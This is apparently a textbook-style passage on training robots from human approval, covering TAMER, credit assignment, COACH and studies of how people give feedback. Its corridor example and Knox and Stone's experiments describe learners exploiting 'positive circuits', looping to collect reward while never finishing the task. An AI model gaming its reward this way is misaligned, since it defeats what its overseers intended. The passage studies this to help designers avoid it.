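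The obvious weakness is that the system must already recognise danger in order to ask about it. Spielberg and Azaria reply that criticality measures only potential harm, so the model may acceptably raise false alarms. For example, it can rate "add some detergent to the laundry" as critical as "add some detergent to the salad" because both mention detergent. But accepting false alarms doesn't help when the wording doesn't reveal the danger. Their example is "put the baby on the balcony", which contains no dangerous word but may be deadly in freezing weather. Their remedy is a list of people and objects so valuable that the robot must always ask about them, so the user must recognise the danger in advance.

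Another problem is that the proposed model takes only the instruction as input, not the state, so "Go to the kitchen" gets the same score whether the tray is empty or holds boiling soup. Approval depends on both state and action, so a usable danger model would need both. Spielberg and Azaria did not build a model, so their paper does not measure how many harmful actions one would miss.

For the tray robot, a sensible plan is to have the approver score all four steps in a state together, using short imagined clips or written descriptions. The designer can pick states where approval models give different scores, then add a fixed list of known dangers and a small random sample. Before the robot carries anything hot, a person should also be ready to block it.

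| Decision | Option | Cost to the approver | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of action | Motor commands | Thousands of judgements an hour | People can't tell good commands from bad |
| | Short movements | Hundreds to thousands an hour | The approver loses sight of the whole task |
| | Sub-tasks | A few per errand | The route and manner stay hidden |
| Timing | Before the action | Constant attention, or a wait at every step | The approver mispredicts the result |
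| | After the action | Can be done later and shared | The harm has already happened |
| | Imagined behaviour | Little judging, but much work to build the model | The real action turns out differently |
| Form of answer | Approve or reject | Least effort | No ranking among acceptable actions |
| | Score | More thought, plus checks for drift | A number changes its meaning over time |
| | Choice among candidates | Several actions to look at each time | The best option may still be bad |
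| Which actions | All | Feasible only for small tables | Fatigue |
| | Random sample | Adjustable | Most dangerous actions run without review |
| | Uncertain ones | Low once the models are good | Models that agree can all be wrong |
| | Dangerous ones | Depends on the threshold | Dangers the system doesn't recognise |

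## Training the controller on approval as a full verdict on each action

The approver has already considered an action's consequences when judging it, so the controller doesn't have to work them out again. It only has to predict how much the approver would approve of each action and take the one with the highest prediction. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) used the game Tetris to introduce a training method based on this idea, also called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) added a way to allow for people's slow reactions.

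Assigning credit is harder in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it and the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions were responsible. An attentive person removes most of this problem by watching an action, judging where it will lead and pressing a button soon afterwards, so the press can only refer to the last few actions.

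### The training loop

The approver has one button for approval and one for disapproval. At every time step, the program goes through the same loop:

1. It checks for a button press since the last step and records it as a number h, such as +1 or −1. If there was none, it skips to step 4, because silence may only mean that the approver has stopped watching.
2. It divides the credit for the press among recent actions, according to how likely each one is to be the action the approver meant.
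3. It compares the press with what it had predicted for those actions and adjusts the predictions.
4. It looks at the present state, predicts the approval for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.
5. It stores the state and action, since the next press may refer to them.

Write δ̂(s, a) for the predicted approval of action a in state s. Knox and Stone used a linear prediction, in which φ(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of weights that the program learns:

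δ̂(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

With a reward table, w is simply the list of entries, and φ picks out the entry for s and a.

The credit for an action depends on f, a probability distribution over human reaction times. If action i began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the reaction time lies between the two:

c_i = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = b

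The credits add up to 1. With α as the step size, which controls how far one press can move the weights, the update is:

error = h − Σ c_i × δ̂(s_i, a_i)

w ← w + α × error × Σ c_i × φ(s_i, a_i)

TAMER simply takes the action with the highest δ̂(s, a), and it usually makes no random moves to try things out. If the robot does something bad, the approver keeps pressing "bad" until the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another, which the robot then tries. This fails when the approver doesn't know about the best action.

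Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people on Tetris and 19 on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers got their programs to clear an average of 66 lines by the third game. Another learner that also updated its predictions step by step had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. TAMER was faster at the start, but people didn't improve the programs much further, and methods that searched directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

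In Mountain Car, the results depended on the trainer. On average, the trained cars did better than a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five attempts and about as well afterwards, but the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the algorithm. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

### Sharing one press among several actions

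In Tetris, the program chose less than one action per second, so people could judge each one separately. In Mountain Car, it chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, which was too fast for people to judge each one separately. Credit assignment matters in faster tasks like this.

Suppose the tray robot takes a step every 0.3 seconds, and the approver presses "bad" because the robot has just walked through a wet patch. The designer assumes that the approver's reaction time is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Each step's credit is then the fraction of that 0.6-second window it fills.

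| Step | Seconds before the press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the wet patch | 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.1 s | 1/6 |
| Onto the wet patch | 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
| Off the wet patch | 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.2 s | 1/3 |
| Towards the guest (still in progress) | 0.1 to 0 | none | 0 |

If all predictions start at zero, the error is −1. With a step size of 0.2, the entries for the first three steps change by −0.033, −0.1 and −0.067. The step onto the wet patch correctly gets the most blame, but the robot now also predicts disapproval for stepping off it, which was the right thing to do. Other presses have to correct this. The entry rises again if the approver praises the robot on another day for leaving a wet patch quickly.

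Later versions of TAMER use the credits differently. The version that Knox and Stone used in most of their later work labels each action with its share of the press and fits the predictions to these labels. Shares from separate presses add up, so the approver can express a stronger opinion by pressing several times quickly. Deep TAMER, which uses neural networks, fits the prediction for each action to the whole press and uses the credit only to weight that example.

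From a table of zeros, all three versions make the same first change, apart from a constant that the step size can absorb. They lead to different values, though. If the same three steps came before the same press every time, the entries would settle here:

| Version | Towards the patch | Onto the patch | Off the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: the weighted sum matches the press | −0.43 | −1.29 | −0.86 |
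| Each share is a label | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Deep TAMER | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under Deep TAMER's rule, repeating one example never makes the bad step's entry differ from those of its neighbours. The entries differ only if the robot reaches the wet patch by different routes or the approver presses at different moments. All three versions benefit from this variety, so a training session should not consist of one repeated errand.

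### Why the robot should ignore later approvals

TAMER uses myopic training, with a discount factor (γ) of 0, so the robot gives no weight to later approvals. Most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor of 0.9 or more. Feeding approvals into such an algorithm causes problems, as a small example shows.

The robot starts in the first of four corridor cells leading to a door, and going through the door ends the episode. The approver wants the robot to leave, so they give +1 for each step forward, including the step through the door, and −0.5 for each step back. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

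If the robot walks straight out, its return is:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ ≈ 3.71

It could instead walk to the last cell and then shuttle between the last two cells forever. One trip back and forth is worth −0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.45 when it begins. The next trip begins two steps later, so it counts 0.95² = 0.9025 times as much, and the endless series is worth:

0.45 ÷ (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 4.62

The robot collects this after three steps forward, so the whole plan is worth:

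1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ × 4.62 ≈ 6.81

At the last cell, the door is therefore worth 1 and shuttling is worth 4.62, so the robot never goes through the door. With γ = 0, it compares +1 with −0.5 in every cell and leaves in four steps.

In every cell, the approver correctly scored the right action above the wrong one. The problem comes from adding up the scores. The approver gives +1 for a step forward because it brings the robot closer to the door, but the algorithm counts that progress again on every trip, even though the robot has just undone it. Van Roy's stepping stone, which earned credit because it led to the goal, fails for the same reason.

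The robot leaves at any discount factor γ below about 0.82 and stays forever at any γ above it. A designer who tests the corridor at 0.8 would see nothing wrong, but the robot would be stuck at 0.85.

The approver could correct the numbers by hand, but only by knowing how the algorithm uses them, because judging how good it is to go through a door would not produce the right values. At γ = 0.95, the penalty for a step back has to be more than about 0.85, or the reward for going through the door has to be more than 4.62. At γ = 0.99, the door reward has to be more than 24.6.

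Another fix is to return the robot to the first cell when it goes through the door and let the rewards continue, which makes the task "continuing" instead of "episodic". Walking forward then earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. Shuttling still earns 6.81, so the robot now goes through the door.

### What happens with real people's rewards

The corridor depends on the approver giving more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone (2014) found that most people do. For *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they reexamined data from 46 people who had trained programs with TAMER. Of these, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism. In an earlier study with a different method, 16 of 18 people gave mostly positive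 reward in the first quarter of training, when the program was at its worst.

Knox and Stone use "positive circuit" to mean a loop that a robot can repeat forever for a positive total reward, like the one in the corridor. To see how often people create such loops, they first gave a learning algorithm 19 reward functions that people had taught in Mountain Car, testing each at a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, none of the 19 cars reached the top of the hill within the 400-step limit, and at γ = 0.99 only one did. Yet all 19 collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the algorithm was maximising reward successfully even though it failed at the task.

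These people had trained cars that acted myopically, and they might have given different rewards to a car that planned ahead. In the next experiment, people therefore trained the same algorithm that was being tested. Workers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. As in TAMER, the robot learned to predict their rewards. It planned its moves with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, recalculating the value of every cell about 40 times between moves. Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

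After exclusions, 42 participants remained, between seven and ten for each discount factor. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and was significantly lower at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0. The groups were too small to show a difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7. Of the 42 sets of rewards, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Even among participants who mostly criticised the robot, half had created one.

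Some participants noticed that praise wasn't working, and one training at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. At γ = 0.99 and above, most people gave more criticism than praise, whereas everyone at γ = 0 gave more praise. The most successful trainers at high discount factors had therefore adapted to the algorithm, when a designer would want the algorithm to adapt to the trainer.

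Relying on criticism alone is risky too. If every step is punished, a robot that plans ahead will look for the quickest way to end the episode. Knox and Stone later added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water was. In that grid, a person who only punishes would teach the robot to fall into the pit.

They also ran the original grid as a continuing task, in which the robot went back to the start after reaching the water. After exclusions, 107 participants remained. Success rates were similar for all discount factors below 1, though slightly higher for γ = 0.99, and giving more praise was no longer associated with failure. This was the first time anyone had used live human rewards alone to reliably train a robot that planned far ahead. The result matches the corridor, where sending the robot back to the first cell also solved the problem.

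### The cost of myopic training

A myopic robot can behave far-sightedly, but only if the approver supplies all the foresight. In Mountain Car, the approver must praise the car for driving away from the goal when it needs momentum. In the tray robot's flat, if the only dry route to a guest begins with two steps away from the guest, the approver must approve both. If the approver disapproves of them for taking the robot further away, the robot will never arrive.

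The approver also has to teach the robot the right action in every state. A robot that plans ahead and knows the layout of the flat could manage with one reward, given when it reaches the guest. With that one reward, a myopic robot would know what to do only in the cell next to the guest. For the tray robot, the approver has to teach the best action in up to 160 states, either by judging it directly or by relying on predictions from similar states. If the guest moves to another chair, much of this teaching is out of date.

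Knox and Stone measured this drawback with two tests on the robots from the continuing task. They used only robots that had reached the water five times within 300 moves, so each had learned a good route.

- They started each robot in ten cells away from its best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten. Success was lower at lower discount factors.
- They blocked a cell on the best route, two cells below the water, so that the robot had to find another way round. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots did so. At γ = 0.9, 1 of 14 did, and at γ = 0 and 0.7 none did.

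The robots with the high discount factor had apparently learned something about where the water was, while the myopic ones had mostly learned a series of moves. The researchers caution that robots trained at different discount factors may not have visited the ten test cells equally often, which would affect the first test. The second test's result is harder to explain away, though it comes from only a few dozen robots in one small grid.

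The apparent advantage of planning ahead in a continuing task depended on a grid small enough for the program to recalculate every cell between moves. In a large task, a program has to concentrate on the states near the robot. Knox and Stone tested such a planner in the same grid, and the robot took 272 moves on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 with the full planner. They attribute this to people's mostly positive rewards, which kept the robot where it had already earned praise. The rewards raised the value of familiar cells, while cells the planner had not yet considered kept their starting value of zero.

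They advise using myopic training in practical applications for now and leaving planning ahead to research. The experiments suggest an easy check for designers who want a longer horizon. Before any robot moves, designers can compute the policy from the collected approvals and see whether it ever finishes the task.

### Training a real robot: Nexi

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal tried TAMER on Nexi, a physical robot with a wheeled base. The trainer held a presentation remote and moved an object around the room, and Nexi had to respond to the object's location.

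The state had only two features, the distance to the object in metres and its angle from the direction Nexi was facing. A motion-capture system with infrared cameras supplied both. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. One button on the remote gave +1 and another gave −1. A third switched learning on and off, and a fourth stopped the robot to prevent collisions.

Moving forward or staying still lasted 1.5 seconds and a turn lasted 2.5 seconds, which gave a person enough time to judge each action. At full speed, the robot moved about 11 centimetres forward or turned about 21 degrees per action. The program spread each press over the actions of the last 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, as in the wet-patch example.

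Nexi predicted approval from the judgements it had already received in similar situations, a method known as k-nearest neighbours. For "move forward", for example, it found the past forward moves where the object's position had been most similar and averaged their labels. The number of neighbours was the square root of the number of examples for that action, rounded down, so with 30 examples it averaged five. Using more neighbours as examples accumulate limits the effect of a single mistaken press.

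The predictions also shrank towards zero as the neighbours became less similar. Otherwise, one or two early presses of the "bad" button could have stopped Nexi from ever trying an action again, even in situations where that action was right. When several actions had the same prediction, Nexi repeated its last action, which kept early movements steady enough for the trainer to judge.

The trainer taught five behaviours from scratch, without any change to the program:

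| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Learning switched on | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop just in front | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object, without driving | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
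| Magnetic control | Move away when the object is behind it, as if repelled | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

Nexi made between 110 and 190 decisions during the 4.7 minutes of the shortest training. A table with ten intervals for distance and ten for angle would have had 400 entries. Predicting from neighbours meant that the trainer didn't have to fill in most of them.

Several sessions failed, nearly always because the robot's record of the situation didn't match what the trainer saw. The most common cause was the object leaving the cameras' view, after which Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position. If the trainer had moved the object to the left while Nexi still had it recorded on the right, a press of "bad" for turning right taught Nexi not to turn towards an object on its right. The trainer had judged the action correctly, but Nexi stored the judgement in the wrong part of the table.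 The researchers fixed this with an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

The other main confusion arose because Nexi took a moment to change its movement after a change of command. Suppose this delay is half a second. The trainer sees the old movement still going on 0.4 seconds after the new command, and presses a button 0.4 seconds later. The trainer is judging the old movement, but the period from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the press falls entirely within the new command, so all the credit goes to the new action. Knox and colleagues chose the long action times to make such mix-ups less likely.

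With the alarm in place, the trainer taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive successful sessions. These behaviours also took far less time to teach than "go to", which was taught before the alarm was added. The improvement can't all be attributed to the alarm, because the trainer had by then gained another half day of experience and found a better way of teaching. Problems of this kind usually don't show up in simulations, because the program and the person get their information from the same simulated world.

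The only trainer was the study's first author, who had helped to invent TAMER. The training times therefore show what an expert can do after a day of adjusting the system, but not how long an ordinary user would need or how often one would fail. The study does show that one program can learn quite different behaviours when only the presses and the object's movements change. Its most useful precaution, which similar training can copy, was to show the trainer the state as the robot had recorded it.

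### Deep TAMER and later work

Two numbers describe Nexi's situation, but a camera picture takes thousands. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced TAMER's simple predictor with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The state was the last two screen pictures, or 51,200 numbers. Before any human training, the program learned from random play to compress each pair of pictures into 100 numbers. The presses then trained only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input and had one output for each of the four actions.

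The program also reused old presses. People pressed a button about once every 25 time steps, but every ten steps the program retrained itself on a sample of all the presses so far. A 15-minute session produced about 1,000 presses. Each new press still had an immediate effect, so the person could see a response.

Nine people trained the program after ten minutes of practice. Its average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and after 15 minutes six of the nine had a program that played better than they did. People can apparently judge a throw better than they can make one. The original TAMER, trained by another nine people on the same pictures, learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in the same 15 minutes. The evidence comes from one game, which Warnell and colleagues picked because other algorithms did badly at it.

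The study also compared two assumptions about how quickly trainers respond. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The older assumption put most of the probability below one second, so it gave those actions only about 1% of the credit. Spreading the credit evenly from 0.2 to 4 seconds gave them just over half, and the programs learned better. Designers should therefore measure how long approvers take in their own task.

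Waiting for the pins also departs from TAMER's starting point, because these people judged a result instead of predicting where an action would lead. This worked in Bowling because each throw shows its result within seconds and hardly affects the next one. If a mistake in an errand shows up minutes later, no reasonable window would reach back far enough, so the approver has to judge the action when it happens.

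Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for feedback that takes less effort than pressing buttons, because people press often at first but rarely later. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a program to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes while a camera recorded their faces. During these sessions, the program learned only from the buttons. The researchers later trained a network to predict the button presses from the faces, and found in simulation that a program could learn from those predictions alone. Visitors who knew that their expressions were supposed to count exaggerated them, which made the predictions more accurate. The predictions may be less accurate for someone at home who isn't exaggerating their expressions for the camera.

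The study of cute robots still used TAMER in 2025 to train a simulated robot. Other recent methods replace the person's judgement with a model's, as Luu and colleagues did with Gemini, or let an operator take over the controls, as HIL-SERL does. MacGlashan and colleagues kept the buttons but dropped the assumption that the approval for an action stays the same as the robot improves.

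## Allowing for how people give approval

TAMER assumes that an approver gives an action the same score however often the robot has taken it before. But studies of human teachers show that people often praise an action they hope to see next, encourage a struggling learner, and praise less once the learner has mastered a step. The designer therefore has to work out what a press meant before choosing an algorithm to learn from it.

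### What people do with a reward button

In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal reported an early test in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a virtual robot in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. Sophie ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.75. At any moment, participants could drag the mouse up for praise or down for blame, which sent a number between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The algorithm ignored the object, because the researchers only wanted to see how people would use the option. All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task.

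The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to direct what Sophie did next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. She had done nothing useful with it yet, so the reward can only have been a hint to use it. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, call messages about future actions "guidance" and messages about past actions "feedback". An algorithm that can't distinguish the two credits the wrong action. If the approver presses "good" to send the tray robot into the hall, the robot learns to favor whatever it did just before. Thomaz and colleagues proposed a second mouse button for guidance, which would make Sophie choose an action involving the object clicked.

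On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and praise was already more common than blame early in training. Participants may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. They may also have given up on blame because it had no visible effect. To give it one, the researchers had Sophie undo her last action after a negative message, for example by putting down what she had just picked up.

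People also changed their methods as they learned how Sophie worked. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and this rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Some said they realised their feedback was helping even when Sophie didn't react at once. Many tried object rewards at first but stopped after noticing, correctly, that they "did not seem to be working".

### Praise as a message

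Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked whether people expect a learner to treat praise as something to collect or as a message that its last action was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues followed with a longer article in 2019, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

In the basic experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Of the 39, 36 gave rewards that a dog could have kept collecting by walking in a loop. Yet 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback, so most people hadn't assumed that dogs ignore later rewards. They were apparently marking steps as right or wrong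 and expected the dog to understand this. Changing the slider's labels made no clear difference to how people taught, whether they could give only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, or only praise and scolding.

The participants did not all mark the same thing, however. Ho and colleagues sorted them by their answers and found two large groups:

- Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones.
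- Sixteen people rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished steps into the garden.

The remaining eight fit neither description. Most of the second group mentioned the house when asked to describe the task, so they understood the goal. They may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later. An algorithm that treats their answers as judgments of single actions will learn that walking backwards is acceptable.

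In further experiments, 540 people trained learners that actually responded to their feedback. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated feedback as a message about the right action. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably went into the house. People did not reduce their rewards when a learner exploited them. Knox and Stone's most successful trainers did give more criticism to a robot that planned ahead, but a designer can't count on trainers adapting in this way.

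People seem to interpret punishment the same way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

The rewards people give for correct actions can also shrink over time. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train one dog over 13 simulated days. The dog's steps were fixed in advance, and it performed perfectly from day 5 to day 11. Rewards for the correct steps on the way to the house started at about 0.9 and fell by about 0.05 a day, but still averaged about 0.43 on day 12. Sophie's trainers instead gave more rewards as time went on. The two results are compatible, because Thomaz and colleagues counted how often people gave a reward, while Ho and colleagues required an answer after every step and measured its size. Sophie's trainers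 also had trouble seeing her progress until she started the task again.

### The same step, praised or criticised

Fading praise might only mean that the trainer is tired. To rule this out, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether the same step gets praise or criticism depending on what the learner did earlier. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing some green cells. They watched three runs and rated every step from −50 to 50. In the third run, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary. Only the first two runs differed between groups. These are the ratings for the first step of the detour:

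| What the dog did in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight through the green cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step earned praise when it was an improvement and criticism when it wasn't. The first group differed statistically significantly from each of the others. Tiredness can't explain these differences, because all the groups had watched the same number of runs.

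MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that advantage is a good model of human feedback. Advantage is how much better an action is than what the learner's current policy would do on average. They show that such feedback changes sign as the learner improves. Suppose that crossing the wet floor is worth 0 to the tray robot, waiting is worth 6 and going round by the hall is worth 10. If the robot nearly always crosses the wet floor, waiting has an advantage of about 6 and deserves praise. Once it nearly always takes the hall, waiting has an advantage of about −4 and deserves criticism.

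The ratings only partly fit this account. A dog that repeats its usual detour does no better or worse than its current policy, so the advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the detour with the shortest route as well as with the dog's past behaviour. The advantage would also have fallen to zero for the dog that performed perfectly for a week, but people still gave it 0.43. The experiments clearly show that feedback depends on the learner's history, but they don't show that people compute advantage.

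### What fading praise does to an average

Suppose the tray robot has started going round by the hall. The approver is delighted and gives +1, then +0.5 the next time, and then 0 three times because the robot now does it routinely. A learner that averages these scores values the hall at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3. If it values waiting at 0.4, it stops going by the hall after the fourth score, although the approver has never objected to that route.

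TAMER skips moments without a press, so silence alone would not cause this. But it would happen if the approver had to answer every time, as in the dog experiments, or if the approver's praise became faint. With scores of 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.36, still below 0.4, so the robot learns to stop doing the right thing even though no score was negative.

A learner that treats feedback as advantage takes a score of 0 to mean that no change is needed. MacGlashan and colleagues built such a learner, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

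### Deriving the COACH update

COACH doesn't predict approval. It stores a policy that gives each action a probability, and each score changes those probabilities directly. The derivation needs these quantities:

- π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and θ is the list of numbers that determines it.
- Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes a in s and then follows its current policy.
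- V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s).
- ρ is the expected return from the start, and d(s) is how often the robot visits s, with later visits discounted.

The starting point is a standard result called the policy gradient theorem, which shows how ρ changes with θ:

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

Multiplying and dividing by π(s, a) turns the inner sum into an average over the actions the robot actually takes:

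∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(s, a) × [∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)] × Q(s, a)

The robot can therefore improve its policy after each action by moving θ in the direction ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a), by an amount proportional to Q(s, a). These moves follow the gradient on average.

Subtracting any number v(s) that is the same for all actions in a state makes no difference to that average. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0:

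Σ_a ∇π(s, a) × v(s) = v(s) × ∇(1) = 0

If v(s) is V(s), what remains is the advantage. COACH puts the person's feedback f in its place, with α as the step size:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

The convergence condition is that the feedback equals the following on average:

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Under this condition, and with step sizes that shrink in the usual way, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. Random mistakes by the approver don't break the condition, because it only concerns averages. Extra praise doesn't break it either, as long as the approver adds the same amount for every action in a state. But the condition fails for people who reward any step onto the path, because they score forward and backward steps alike.

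The approver also can't see the robot's policy and has to infer it from behaviour. People do this well in a small grid. In one experiment, 37 participants' estimates of a dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average. They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. That correlation was 0.44 in the 2019 article, although Ho and colleagues originally reported 0.85.

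Suppose the tray robot has only two actions, the hall and waiting, which start with equal probability. COACH stores a preference for each, turns the preferences into probabilities with the exponential (softmax) formula, and uses a step size of 1. The score of +1 raises the probability of the hall from 50% to 73%, and +0.5 raises it to 78%. The three zeros don't change it. The robot still waits about one time in five, and if the approver then gives −1 for waiting, the probability of the hall rises to 94%. The approver can therefore save their effort for mistakes, but has to respond when the robot makes one.

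### How COACH compares with other learners

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared three learners in a simulated 8 × 5 grid, with a program giving the feedback. They ran each combination 99 times. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that maximises reward over time.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal or a forbidden cell | Learns well | Can fail | Slow unless feedback also reaches earlier actions |
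| Fixed verdict on each action | Fails | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage over the current policy | Mostly fails at first, and 14% of runs still do badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never reach the goal | Best |

COACH's guarantee doesn't cover fixed verdicts, but it performed well with them, so it may be the safer choice when the designer is unsure how an approver gives feedback. The bottom row is less decisive than it looks, partly because the program computed advantage exactly from the learner's policy, which no person can do. As printed, the paper's rule for TAMER in this test also adds up the scores instead of averaging them. Under that rule a zero leaves an action's total unchanged, so TAMER's failures may come from early praise for mediocre actions accumulating.

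### Five behaviours on the TurtleBot

COACH was also the learner on the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues' small wheeled robot. The trainer had buttons for +1, +4 and −1 and taught five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder:

- Push–pull: drive to the ball when it is far away, and back off when it is near.
- Hide: back away from the ball when it is near, and turn away when it is far.
- Ball following: drive to the ball.
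- Alternate: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, did the same with the cylinder, and then put out both.
- Cylinder navigation: drive to the cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4 when it arrived. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

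In the last of these, one press has to strengthen a long series of actions. COACH keeps a fading record e of what the robot has done, called an eligibility trace, and applies the feedback to the whole record:

e ← λ × e + ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

Here s and a come from six decisions, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier to allow for the trainer's reaction time. The number λ sets how fast the record fades. For +1 and −1 it was 0.95, so an action's share halved in about 0.45 seconds. For +4 it was 0.9999, so the share took almost four minutes to halve. Every training session was shorter than that, so a +4 press strengthened nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

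COACH learned all five behaviours. TAMER, with the same image features, learned push–pull, hide and ball following but failed at the other two. It tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones. For example, after the trainer taught it about the cylinder, it drifted off course on the way to the ball.

MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this forgetting. They used many quick presses to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. Suppose TAMER predicted an approval of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single press worth 1 would lower the prediction for staying, and if it fell below 3, the robot would drive. With COACH, any positive press for staying makes staying more likely.

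The comparison favours COACH in some respects. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately praised the robot less as it improved, which is the kind of feedback COACH expects. TAMER failed at cylinder navigation at least partly because it can't spread one press over a long series of actions, so that failure is weak evidence about how to interpret feedback. The failure at alternating and the test in which praise made the robot drive off are better evidence.

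### Feedback as evidence about the best action

A designer can also treat each press as a clue to which action the approver thinks is best. How much a press reveals then depends on how likely this person is to press "good" when the action is right and when it is wrong, and hardly at all on the size of the score.

Griffith and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2013, called policy shaping. As He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, describe it, the method uses the difference between the numbers of "good" and "bad" labels. Probability theory shows why the difference is enough. Suppose the approver labels an action correctly with probability C, and the action is as likely to be right as wrong to begin with. Then:

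odds that the action is right = [C ÷ (1 − C)]^(good labels − bad labels)

With C = 0.8, each "good" multiplies the odds by 4 and each "bad" divides them by 4. Two "good" labels give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If the approver then presses "bad" by mistake, the probability falls only to 80%.

Loftin and colleagues extended this idea to silence. People differ in when they bother to press, and the same silence can point in opposite directions. These two invented approvers make the same share of outright mistakes:

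| | Right action: praise / silence / criticism | Wrong action: praise / silence / criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 76% / 20% / 4% | 4% / 80% / 16% |
| Mostly criticises | 16% / 80% / 4% | 4% / 20% / 76% |

The person who mostly praises is four times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one, so their silence is evidence that the action was wrong. Silence from the person who mostly criticises is equally strong evidence that the action was right. If someone is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, their silence carries no information.

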